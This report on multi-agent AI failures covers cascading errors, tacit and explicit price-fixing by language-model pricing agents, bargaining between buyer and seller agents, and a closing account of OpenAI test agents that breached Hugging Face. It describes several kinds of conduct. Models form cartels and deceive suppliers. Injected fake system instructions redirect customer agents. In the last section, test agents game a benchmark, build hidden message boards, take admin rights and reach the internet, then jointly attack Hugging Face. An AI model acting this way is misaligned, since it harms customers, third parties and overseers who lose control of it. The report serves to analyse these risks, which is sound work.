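The company should cancel the orders and remove the false number from every agent's memory, even before it knows whether the number came from an attacker or an honest error. The cause matters afterwards, because an attacker may try again by another route, while an honest error calls for a better chart reader or an independent check.

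### Whether ASI08 covers these failures

OWASP's entry on cascading failures, ASI08, covers the misread chart because a single fault spread between agents and the damage grew. The entry's controls would also have helped, since a person who had to approve the rush order could have compared it with last year's sales.

The other mechanisms fit ASI08 less well. In the substation example, two agents understood the same word differently, but there was no false output to propagate. Conformity bias spreads from agent to agent, but it can begin with a reasonable opinion that nobody challenges. In monoculture collapse, nothing spreads, because the five fraud detectors each fail separately on the same input. ASI08 would apply there only if an assessor treated the shared model as the fault and ignored the requirement that the fault propagate.

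Some controls may also be present but ineffective. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt describe an executor that invents a software function and a verifier that approves the work because the executor has been reliable before. The system has a verification step, as OWASP recommends, but the verifier does not check the work independently. Even Byzantine fault tolerance, a family of methods that let a group reach a correct decision despite faulty members, assumes that only a limited number of members fail at once.

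An operator can measure how independent agents' errors are by giving the agents the same test questions separately and counting how often they are wrong together. If two agents are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 1% of the questions. If both are wrong on 8%, the second agent adds little as a check. The test questions need to resemble the real work, because agents that fail independently on easy cases may still fail together on unusual ones.

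### The four questions

| Question | An error that spreads | Agents that fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker? | No | No |
| Compromised agent or broken rule? | No agent is compromised, though the first one makes a mistake | No agent is compromised, but all share a weakness |
| Harm if each agent ran alone? | The first mistake would still occur, but it would not spread | Each agent would make the same mistake; the group adds only false confidence |
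| Control that would have stopped it? | An independent check before agents act on a claim, which OWASP lists | A check that does not share the agents' weakness; OWASP recommends comparing several sources, but ASI08 does not require different models |

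## Pricing agents that keep prices high without agreeing to

An error that spreads through a company's agents usually harms the company, but pricing agents can harm customers while doing their job well. Suppose two rival petrol stations each let an agent set prices, and each agent predicts that the other will match any cut. Neither station would gain much by cutting, so both agents may keep prices high. Economists use the term tacit collusion when rivals hold prices above the competitive level without agreeing to or communicating about it. Agents that conspire through hidden messages are a different problem, because a defender could at least look for the messages.

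### Why a seller might not undercut

In a simple example, two sellers set new prices each round. If both charge a high price, each earns 10. If one seller undercuts the other, it earns 15 in that round by taking some of the other seller's customers. The other seller then lowers its price permanently, and both earn 6 in every later round.

Whether undercutting pays depends on how much a seller values future profit. Let δ be the value of a profit in the next round relative to the same profit now. If δ is 0.9, earning 10 next round is worth 9 now, and earning 10 the round after that is worth 8.1.

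Colluding forever is worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + …, which equals 10/(1 − δ). Undercutting now is worth 15 + 6δ + 6δ² + …, or 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Colluding therefore pays at least as well when

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 10 ≥ 15 − 9δ, so **δ must be at least 5/9**, or about 0.56. When δ is 0.9, colluding is worth 100 and undercutting 69, but when δ is 0.5, colluding is worth 20 and undercutting 21.

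The punishment has to last more than one round. If the rival restored its high price after one round, an undercutter would gain 5 and then lose at most 4, so undercutting would always be profitable. With two rounds of punishment, colluding is more profitable than undercutting only if δ is at least about 0.72.

Collusion also becomes harder as the number of sellers grows. If *n* sellers of an identical product share a market equally, one of them could win the whole market with a small price cut and earn nearly *n* times its usual profit. If competition afterwards leaves no profit, δ must be at least 1 − 1/*n* for collusion to last, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.8 for five.

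Both high and low prices can last in the game. Low prices can last because a seller that raises its price alone loses customers. Only experiments can show which outcome agents reach.

### Two GPT-4 agents in a simulated market

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran the first well-known experiment of this kind with language models. Two firms sold similar products that cost 1 per unit to supply. At prices *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first firm sold

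*q*₁ = 100 × *A*₁/(*A*₁ + *A*₂ + 1)

units, where *A*₁ = e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) measures how attractive its product is and *A*₂ does the same for its rival. The 1 stands for the option of buying nothing.

The competitive benchmark is the Nash price, at which neither firm can earn more in a single round by changing its price alone. Here it is 1.47, and each firm earns 22.29 a round. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92 and earn 33.75 from each, and customers would buy about 73 units in total instead of 94.

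The formula also shows that a firm could earn about 41 in one round by cutting its price to about 1.66 while its rival charges the monopoly price. With these profits in place of 10, 15 and 6, colluding is more profitable than undercutting when δ is at least about 0.39, so collusion is easier to sustain than in the simple game.

Each firm's agent ran on GPT-4. Every round, it received its cost, its sales and profits, both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds, and notes it had written to itself. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and neither prompt mentioned collusion.

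Both prompts made long-run profit the top priority. The first also instructed the agent to avoid actions that "undermine profitability". The second encouraged riskier experiments and included a note that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. The researchers ran each prompt 21 times, with 300 rounds in each run.

Over the last 50 rounds, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The second prompt produced an average price of 1.69. The first produced substantially higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits close to a monopolist's.

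### Whether the agents punish price cuts

Fish and colleagues looked for punishment in the agents' writing and prices. Of 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then returned to early rounds of past runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. The agent charged 0.039 more on average. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. The procedure also erased the agent's other notes, but that cannot explain the opposite effects of the two kinds of sentence.

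The evidence from prices is weaker. An agent with the first prompt cut its price by about 0.01 in the round after its rival cut by 0.10, and the response then faded. With the second prompt, the response was about a fifth as large. If the rival kept its price down, the cuts by the agent with the first prompt would add up to about 0.02.

Punishment that mild would not deter undercutting. By these estimates, if a firm cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 and kept it there, its rival would settle at about 1.87. The undercutter would then earn about 39 a round, more than the 33.75 from colluding. The estimates describe average responses to everyday price changes, so a large cut might provoke a stronger reaction. Forcing one agent to make such a cut would test this.

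When an agent with the first prompt competed against one with the second, the second agent charged less and earned more, which also suggests that undercutting can be profitable. The high prices therefore seem to result more from agents expecting a price war than from the punishment they would actually face.

### What newer models do

In February 2026, two years and several model generations after the original experiment, Fish and colleagues repeated it with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, still about 22% above the competitive price, and the average profit was 27.19. If both firms had charged 1.79 throughout, each would have earned about 32.5, so prices must have varied between firms, rounds or runs. This does not look like two sellers holding a steady common price.

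*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports a similar markup of 22% for two patient agents, which place a high value on future profit. The markup rose to 36% with three sellers, then fell to 11% with four and 3% with five. The rise from two to three does not fit the simple game, perhaps because an extra seller lowers the competitive price and leaves more room for a markup. Prices also fell when the sellers differed in patience. Collusion broke down entirely when a language model faced a Q-learning agent, which uses an older trial-and-error learning method and could not interpret the model's attempts to cooperate.

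In a 2025 follow-up paper, Fish and colleagues found that models from Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini series share this tendency with OpenAI's models, though its strength varied from model to model.

Some experiments find no collusion. In *Experimental Evidence on How Gen AI Pricing Agents Compete—or Collude*, Bagaria, Wai and colleagues report that advanced models can settle on competitive prices. They describe their results as small in scale and say that the risk of collusion depends heavily on factors such as how often the agents interact.

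### Cartels among vending machines

Agents that can communicate sometimes collude openly. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench, in which a model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make money from a vending machine. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can message one another.

| Reported in 2026 | Models in the Arena | Price-fixing |
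|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 organised a cartel |
| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Only Fable 5 initiated collusion |
| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six runs |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None of the three colluded |

Inc. quotes a message from the February test in which Opus 4.6 told one rival that it was already coordinating with another. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs suggests that Fable 5 may have colluded more because it engaged more with the other agents in general.

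The July cartels were fragile. According to Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to sell drinks for at least $2.15 a bottle, then immediately cut its price to $2.14. Opus 5 lost all its water sales overnight and matched the cut the next day. Sol then complained to the simulation's management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5. The two-seller game explains the incentive to undercut. Three sellers of the same bottled water share the customers at $2.15, but whoever charges a cent less can take them all.

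Opus 5 broke 11 truces across the runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later moved towards similar arrangements.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no collusion by the three newest models, although all of them deceived suppliers. These results do not establish that newer models have stopped fixing prices, because the three played only four Arena games and each set of tests used different rivals. The models in the July tests also knew they were in a simulation, and Inc. Russia reports that the researchers regarded the benchmark more as a source of individual observations than as a basis for firm comparisons.

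The agents in these cartels made explicit agreements, so their collusion was not tacit. The cartels still show that a model given only the goal of making money can end up fixing prices. *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes the same behaviour in a simulated auction, where agents used an optional chat channel to set price floors.

### Collusion or slow learning

The simulated markets are simple, as Fish and colleagues concede, and leave out much of what real sellers face, such as new competitors. The researchers also tested only one run length. They did find high prices when demand fluctuated and when one firm's product was better than the other's. They argue that real markets could be worse, since their agents could communicate only through prices. That is plausible for two sellers, but the markup of only 3% with five sellers suggests that prices may not stay high in markets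 with more sellers.

The results also depend on how the agents' instructions are worded. In an auction experiment by Fish and colleagues, agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments often bid well below what the item was worth to them, while agents reminded that higher bids win more auctions bid almost its full value. Fish and colleagues see this sensitivity as part of the danger, because a merchant cannot tell which innocent phrase will raise prices. When they asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it answered that it would not.

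Two results count against the hardest objection to answer, which is that the agents might simply be slow to discover that a lower price would earn them more. In that case their prices would look collusive, but better models would presumably correct the mistake. When the researchers tested GPT-4 without a competitor, it reached near-optimal prices within 100 rounds in all three runs. They also questioned 20 agents with the first prompt, and all of them said that undercutting usually sells more.

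These answers rule out general incompetence, but the best price is harder to find when a rival keeps changing its own. Some of the agents' behaviour, such as charging more than a monopolist would, still looks like poor optimisation. In another test, agents were told that earlier profit was always preferable to later profit, which should make undercutting more attractive. The average price barely changed, at 1.685 compared with 1.689. This may mean that the agents were not weighing future profits as the game assumes, although a mild preference for earlier profit would not bring δ below 0.39 anyway.

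High prices in the experiments probably result from both strategic caution and imperfect learning. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* argues that the distinction matters little for enforcement, because authorities target conduct, since nobody can verify how human executives reason either. Customers also pay the same price in both cases. But the distinction affects whether high prices are likely to last, because a learning failure should fade as models improve, while a strategy that earns more money may not.

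### What a security review would find

A security team could examine both petrol stations' agents without finding a violation. Each agent is allowed to set prices and reads its rival's price from a public sign. Nobody has forged a message or tampered with a memory. Both agents are pursuing the goal their owners gave them.

The victims are also outside the system that each team protects. Drivers lose money, but they lose no data and can still buy petrol, so confidentiality, integrity and availability all hold. OWASP's entry on rogue agents covers only agents that depart from their function, and its entry on misaligned behaviour covers only deception or a misread goal. Neither describes an agent that earns more by not starting a price war. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt propose "emergent collusion" as a new threat class, but it mainly concerns agents that approve one another's work.

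Testing an agent by itself could hide the problem. An agent that is the only seller should charge the monopoly price, so a team would count that price as a sign of competence. Fish and colleagues used this test to choose GPT-4 for their experiment. A team can find the harm only by running the agents against each other and comparing their prices with the competitive level, which is much harder to estimate in a real market than in a simulated one.

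The owners have little reason to look, because they benefit from the high prices. One seller might still switch to the prompt that encourages undercutting, since the agent with that prompt earned more when the two agents had different prompts. But when both agents in the experiment used it, prices remained about 15% above the competitive level.

A marketplace operator or a regulator has more options, such as encouraging new sellers to enter or discouraging sellers from all using the same pricing model. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes rules for the market as a whole instead of changes to each agent. It builds on an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models divided up a market without communicating. Any such rule would also require a way to recognise collusion from the outside.

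### What competition law can reach

Competition law works best when people have made an agreement and software carries it out. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing And AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* describes a 2016 British case in which two poster sellers on Amazon agreed not to undercut each other and programmed their pricing software to undercut everyone else. When the software malfunctioned, their employees complained to each other by email, which gave the authorities written evidence of the agreement.

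The law can also reach rivals that knowingly pool confidential data in a shared pricing tool. The US Department of Justice argues that this can be illegal per se, so it does not have to prove harm. Sheppard Mullin's *Collusion By Code* (2026) reports that the department settled in November 2025 with RealPage, whose software featured in a lawsuit against large landlords, and barred the company from using real-time, granular pricing data. In 2026 the department's acting head of criminal antitrust enforcement warned that companies could be prosecuted for collusive agreements made through pricing tools.

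Two independent agents that watch public prices have neither made an agreement nor shared confidential data. The law firm Axinn reported that panellists at a 2026 conference described a "Bob" test, under which an exchange of information that would be illegal between humans is still illegal through an algorithm. By the same reasoning, if two station managers may lawfully watch each other's signs and avoid a price war, it is probably lawful for their agents to do the same.

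Mondaq's *When Bots Set Prices* reports that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has warned of "agentic collusion" and of algorithms whose predictable reactions make tacit coordination easier. The warning does not resolve the legal difficulty that tacit coordination involves no agreement. If real companies' agents formed the vending-machine cartels, they would be easier to prosecute than tacit coordination, because the agents' messages record a proposal and its acceptance. A court would still have to decide whether to attribute those messages to the companies.

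### The four questions

| Question | Tacit collusion through prices | Cartel formed by messages |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker? | No | No |
| Compromised agent or broken rule? | No agent is compromised, and without an agreement probably no law is broken | No agent is compromised, but the agreement would probably break competition law if it bound real firms |
| Harm if each agent ran alone? | Not from collusion, though a sole seller would also charge high prices | No, a cartel needs at least two sellers |
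| Control that would have stopped it? | Changes to the market, such as more sellers or different pricing algorithms; neither OWASP nor MAESTRO lists them | A ban on discussing prices with rivals, backed by checks on messages; the frameworks' message controls check authenticity and safety, not competition |

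## Buyer and seller agents that get the better of one another

When one agent buys for its principal and another sells for a different principal, the loser is a party to the deal, unlike the customers harmed by tacit collusion, who take no part in setting the price. Each agent serves its principal partly by leaving the other side with less, so an outcome that one principal would report as a problem may be what the other wanted.

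### Dividing a gain of 40

Suppose a seller will accept 60 or more for a used bicycle and a buyer will pay up to 100. At a price *p* between those limits, the seller gains *p* − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − *p*. The gains always add up to 40, so the agents are bargaining over how to divide that amount.

If a buyer would pay up to 100 and a seller would accept as little as 60, an even split gives a price of 80 and a gain of 20 each. If the seller has a stronger agent that gets 90, the price is only 12.5% higher, but the buyer's gain falls by half, to 10, even though neither agent has lied or exceeded its authority.

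Whether this harms the buyer depends on what the outcome is compared with. The buyer is 10 better off than with no deal, and nobody owed the buyer an even split. But an agent as capable as the seller's would have gained the buyer 10 more, and that is the comparison that matters to someone choosing an agent.

Other outcomes are clearly failures. If the agents agree on a price of 105, the buyer's agent has exceeded its limit and left the buyer 5 worse off than with no deal. If the agents never agree, the buyer and seller miss out on the whole gain of 40.

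### What a weaker agent costs its owner

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain with one another over real products, from electronics to houses. The buyer and seller agents both knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer had a budget, and the agents had up to 30 rounds to agree.

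To measure the cost of a weaker agent, the researchers compared seven pairings on the 39 negotiations that all seven completed. In the baseline, DeepSeek-R1 was both buyer and seller. The table shows five of the pairings.

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount from retail price | Average payment compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | Baseline |
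| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1.1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 6.9% lower |

A weak agent cost sellers more than buyers. The percentages understate the losses because they are measured against the price rather than the gain from the deal. If the bicycle's price fell 14.1%, from 80 to 68.7, the seller's gain would drop from 20 to 8.7. If the price rose 2.1% instead, the buyer would lose about 8% of the gain. The average payment was about $1.4 million, though, so the last column mostly reflects sales of expensive property.

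Some agents also made errors that no owner would want. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while the other OpenAI models and both DeepSeek models stayed below 3%. When selling to a buyer with very little money, Qwen2.5-7B agreed to sell below cost almost 18.5% of the time. Weaker buyer agents sometimes kept haggling after the seller had named a final price, until they ran out of rounds.

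The oddest error was paying more than the retail price, which happened mostly when the buyer's budget was 20% above retail. The seller would ask about the budget, and the buyer's agent would disclose it despite being told not to unless necessary. The seller would then raise its offer towards that figure, and the buyer would accept.

Zhu and colleagues also found that buyers with large budgets bargained less. The largest and smallest average discounts differed by nearly 9 percentage points, partly because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only stay within it by getting a discount.

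A payment service that refuses payments over the budget would stop overspending, whichever model the buyer used. Setting the limit at the retail price would also stop the overpayment. But a spending limit would not help the bicycle's buyer, who authorised a price of up to 100 and paid 90.

### A trial with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in which agents traded the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents, each with $100 to spend, then bargained on Slack without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

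For research, Anthropic also ran three extra copies of the market, without telling the employees which of the four was real. In two of the copies, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

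Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers an average of $24.18, compared with $18.63 in deals between two Opus agents. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated gap of $2.45 for the same item, so differences in what people bought may explain much of it.

The employees barely noticed the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the Haiku results, even though they could see both sets. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not change prices by a statistically significant amount, so an owner who suspected a disadvantage could not easily correct it with better instructions.

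The market with real trades used only Opus, so nobody lost real money to a stronger model. The participants were volunteers trading with their own colleagues, and Anthropic notes that agents working for companies might face very different incentives.

### Too many choices and the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches for businesses, questions their agents, receives offers and pays for one.

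An order that meets every requirement is worth twice the average price of its items to the customer, and any other order is worth nothing. If the price of the right meal averages $20, a customer who pays $20 for it gains $20, while one who pays $20 for the wrong meal loses $20.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers when they received only the three businesses that matched best. With an ordinary text search, increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw.

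Bansal and colleagues suspect that talking to unsuitable businesses clutters an agent's context and makes a poor offer more likely to arrive early. Their agents tended to accept early offers, choosing the first 60–100% of the time and usually ignoring the third. Even in the most balanced result, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

If real agents behaved this way, a business could gain more by replying faster than by lowering its prices. But the experiment may not show that agents pass up better deals. A companion test of whether the order of search results matters used three identical businesses. If the offers in this experiment were also identical, the customer lost nothing by taking the first one. A test in which the best offer arrives last would show whether agents pass up better deals.

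A marketplace could remove the reward for speed by holding offers for a minute and delivering them together. It should also shuffle them, because one small model, Qwen3-4B, chose the third business in the search results more than half the time.

### A race that the rules allowed

Trading bots on the Ethereum blockchain had a similar race for speed years before agents used language models. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) recorded how they competed. At the time, a proposed trade waited in public until a "miner" added it to a block of transactions, and a new block was made about every 15 seconds. Each trade offered the miner a fee, and miners had an incentive to put the trades with the highest fees first. A bot that saw a rival going after a profitable trade could therefore offer a higher fee to get ahead of it.

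On 15 November 2018, someone mistakenly offered to buy an obscure token at ten times its market price. Buying the token at the normal price and reselling it to that person was worth about $267. Two bots made 85 bids for the opportunity in less than 14 seconds. The miner had probably fixed the order of transactions after about five, so the winner paid only about $5 and the loser about $1.50 for a failed trade.

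The bots could not detect that the auction was over. By the end, the highest bid would have cost about $340 if it had won, more than the prize was worth. Bidding more than the prize is worth can still make sense for a bot that must pay part of its bid even if it loses.

Over time, the bots placed more bids with shorter delays. They also tended to raise their bids by the minimum allowed, 12.5%, which Daian and colleagues interpret as a move towards unspoken cooperation at the miners' expense. People who had mistyped their trades left public comments begging one bot for their money back. Ethereum's software accepted every trade and bid as valid.

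The race also threatened the blockchain itself. One Ethereum block contained a trade that earned 101.6 ether, while the miner's standard reward for a block was 3 ether. When a trade earns enough, miners can profit by replacing recent blocks and taking the trade for themselves. This would harm everyone who relies on the record of past payments.

Blocking one bot would have left the same opportunity for the next, because under the market's rules whoever paid for the earliest place won. The remedies therefore had to change how the market ordered trades. Daian and colleagues cite research on frequent batch auctions, which process all the orders from a short interval together, so arriving a millisecond earlier brings no advantage. *SoK* (2022), a survey of ways to prevent manipulation of transaction order, draws on research into "order-fair" protocols, which limit any single participant's power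 to rearrange transactions.

Ethereum's most widely used remedy, software called MEV-Boost, changed both the rules and what participants could see. Validators, who have since replaced miners, use it to obtain blocks from specialist builders, and bots pay the builders for a place in those blocks. CoinDesk's *How 2 Brothers Allegedly Cheated a Noxious-But-Accepted Ethereum Practice for $25M* (2024) reports that about 90% of validators used it. An intermediary called a relay hides each block's contents until the validator has signed a commitment to publish it unchanged, as BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* explains. MEV-Boost does not stop bots from profiting at other users' expense. According to CoinDesk, it was meant to let everyone compete for those profits more equitably.

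### Where bargaining becomes an attack

Bansal and colleagues also tested what happens when businesses put manipulative text in the descriptions that customers' agents read. The psychological tactics were fake awards, invented popularity and warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. They also tried two prompt injections. A basic one posed as a system instruction to always choose a certain restaurant, and a stronger one posed as an emergency alert that told agents not to contact the restaurant's competitors.

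Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all the manipulation, and GPT-4.1 did almost as well. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted the psychological tactics but was somewhat vulnerable to the stronger injection. Injections often led GPT-4o and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send every payment to the manipulative business. The two smaller models also sent it extra payments in response to fake awards and false claims of popularity.

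The study calls the psychological tactics persuasion, but all three rely on fabricated facts. Honest advertising appears only in the control condition. The stronger injection also combines an order with a false claim that a rival has closed after an *E. coli* outbreak. An agent that avoided the rival may have obeyed the order or believed the claim. Testing the order and the claim separately would show which had worked.

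An injected instruction is clearly an attack, because it makes the buyer's agent follow the seller instead of its own principal, while a true statement that another customer has offered 85 for the bicycle is clearly bargaining. Many tactics between these two are harder to classify, and the last two columns of the table are an interpretation of the frameworks' wording.

| Move | Example | Bargaining or attack? | Do the frameworks list it? |
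|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Urgent or emotional language without a false statement | Usually bargaining | Not as a separate OWASP entry; Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt propose one on emotional framing |
| False claims | An invented award | Deception and possibly fraud, though the buyer's agent still serves its principal | Partly: OWASP's T7 covers deceptive agents, and MAESTRO lists false reviews that promote a malicious agent |
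| Exploiting a known weakness | Replying first to a model that takes the first offer | Depends on the weakness and the market's rules | Huang names it as a risk, but MAESTRO's marketplace layer leaves it out |
| Injected instructions | A fake system message in an offer | Attack | Yes, in OWASP's T6 and ASI01 |

T7 would mainly help the seller's security team, which could test whether its own agent lies. The buyer's team needs a defence against someone else's agent. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt's proposed "trust misuse between legitimate agents" comes closer to covering this case, but their example involves agents working together in one workflow, not rivals with a reason to mislead each other.

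Attacks that use known weaknesses are the hardest to classify. If a seller asks for the buyer's budget and the buyer's agent reveals it, the seller has deliberately caused a breach of confidentiality. That meets the definition of an attack, but human sellers routinely ask the same question, so the fault lies more with the agent that answered. The case would be different if the seller tried thousands of meaningless strings until one made a particular model disclose the buyer's budget.

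The question and the string differ in whether they give the other agent a reason that its principal could weigh. A true deadline or rival offer gives such a reason, while the string works only because the model is defective. This test doesn't settle what to do about a seller that replies quickly to exploit a buyer agent's preference for first offers. No market could sensibly ban prompt replies, so the better remedy is to collect all the offers before showing any to the agent.

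A criminal case over MEV-Boost shows how differently a court may judge such conduct. In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno used eight bait purchases to attract bots that profit by buying just before a large order and selling just after it. According to BTC-ECHO, the brothers' validator then deliberately signed its commitment incorrectly. A relay failed to check the signature properly and revealed the bots' planned trades. The brothers replaced their bait purchases with large sales, and the bots lost about $25 million.

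A security engineer would call this an attack, since the brothers exploited a missing check to read data that the relay was supposed to hide. Prosecutors charged them with fraud, which requires deception. Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reports that the first trial ended without a verdict. DL News' *Court dispatch* reports that the defence argued at a later hearing that the bait included no promise about the order of trades.

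The judge acquitted the brothers in November 2026. Protos' *Code is Law* reports that she found prosecutors had not proved any material misrepresentation, and that she described Ethereum as an adversarial environment with "no terms of use". She did not decide whether the scheme was moral or broke other laws. A marketplace for agents could avoid some of this uncertainty by stating in its terms which tactics it forbids.

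### The four questions

| Question | A stronger bargainer | A race to be first | An injected instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker? | No | No | Yes, the business that planted it |
| Compromised agent or broken rule? | Neither | Neither, if the market allows bids for priority | Yes, the buyer's agent follows the seller's instruction |
| Harm if each agent ran alone? | No, the loss comes from the gap between the two agents | Partly: one bot could still exploit a mistyped trade, but there would be no bidding race | Yes, an agent could read the same text on an ordinary web page |
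| Control that would have stopped it? | A comparably capable agent or a check against other prices; spending limits, which the frameworks list, only cap the loss | A different rule for ordering offers or trades, which neither OWASP nor MAESTRO lists | Checks on incoming text and limits on what the agent may do, which OWASP lists |

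## The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI had put each agent in its own sandbox and meant it to work alone, but hundreds of them carried out the attack together.

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI described the breach and its own response in the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint report by METR and Redwood Research, examines what the agents did and why. Redwood's chief scientist was one of the three investigators.

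### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures hacking ability. Each task names a flaw in a target program, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

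Some of the tasks are impossible because the flag can't be reached through the named flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. METR cites a higher estimate from the benchmark's creators, who think 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited through the named flaw. Both figures could be right if models captured some flags by other routes.

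Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they believed that a second check of their action records would disqualify any flag obtained by cheating. Although OpenAI ran no such check, the agents spent days looking for a way to fool it, and the search led them to Hugging Face.

### From a note in May to a breach in July

The agents' habit of leaving messages began during training. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file left a note in a software repository that many agents shared, asking for the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the repository into a message board.

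| Date | What the agents did | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the repository | An OpenAI team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the repository | An alert led OpenAI's responders to the board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the repository until it failed | OpenAI found the compromise, rebuilt the repository, which erased the board, and resumed testing |
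| 8 July | Set up new message boards | |
| 10 July | Found exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them | |
| 11 July | Read files on a Hugging Face server, then ran commands there | |
| 12 July | Many stopped running at the same moment | |
| 13 July | Lost access to Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and link its agents to the intrusion |
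| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role |

OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The OpenAI and METR reports differ on some details. For instance, OpenAI counts 14 exposed user credentials, whereas METR mentions two working ones.

OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. When they warned Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of the credentials, so the companies realised they might be investigating the same incident.

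Hugging Face later published a technical post-mortem. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, one of the employees who wrote it, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He said it was mapping out what it could do, with some caution.

### What the agents did as a group

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the main board, and between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

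Some agents acted as managers. One with a large computing budget sent roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients passed parts of the work on. Nine of 30 sampled agents had received work that originated with it. The agents also developed rules for sharing resources, which let an agent claim ownership of a file, ask others to wait or veto a plan. These rules worked unevenly. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none arrived.

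Agents recruited others most explicitly for experiments on how the test was scored. The manager appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to risk failing their own tasks. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that its score was already lost, but that the information it could gain would "save hundreds". The agent wrote in its reasoning that it would honour its commitment, though METR did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

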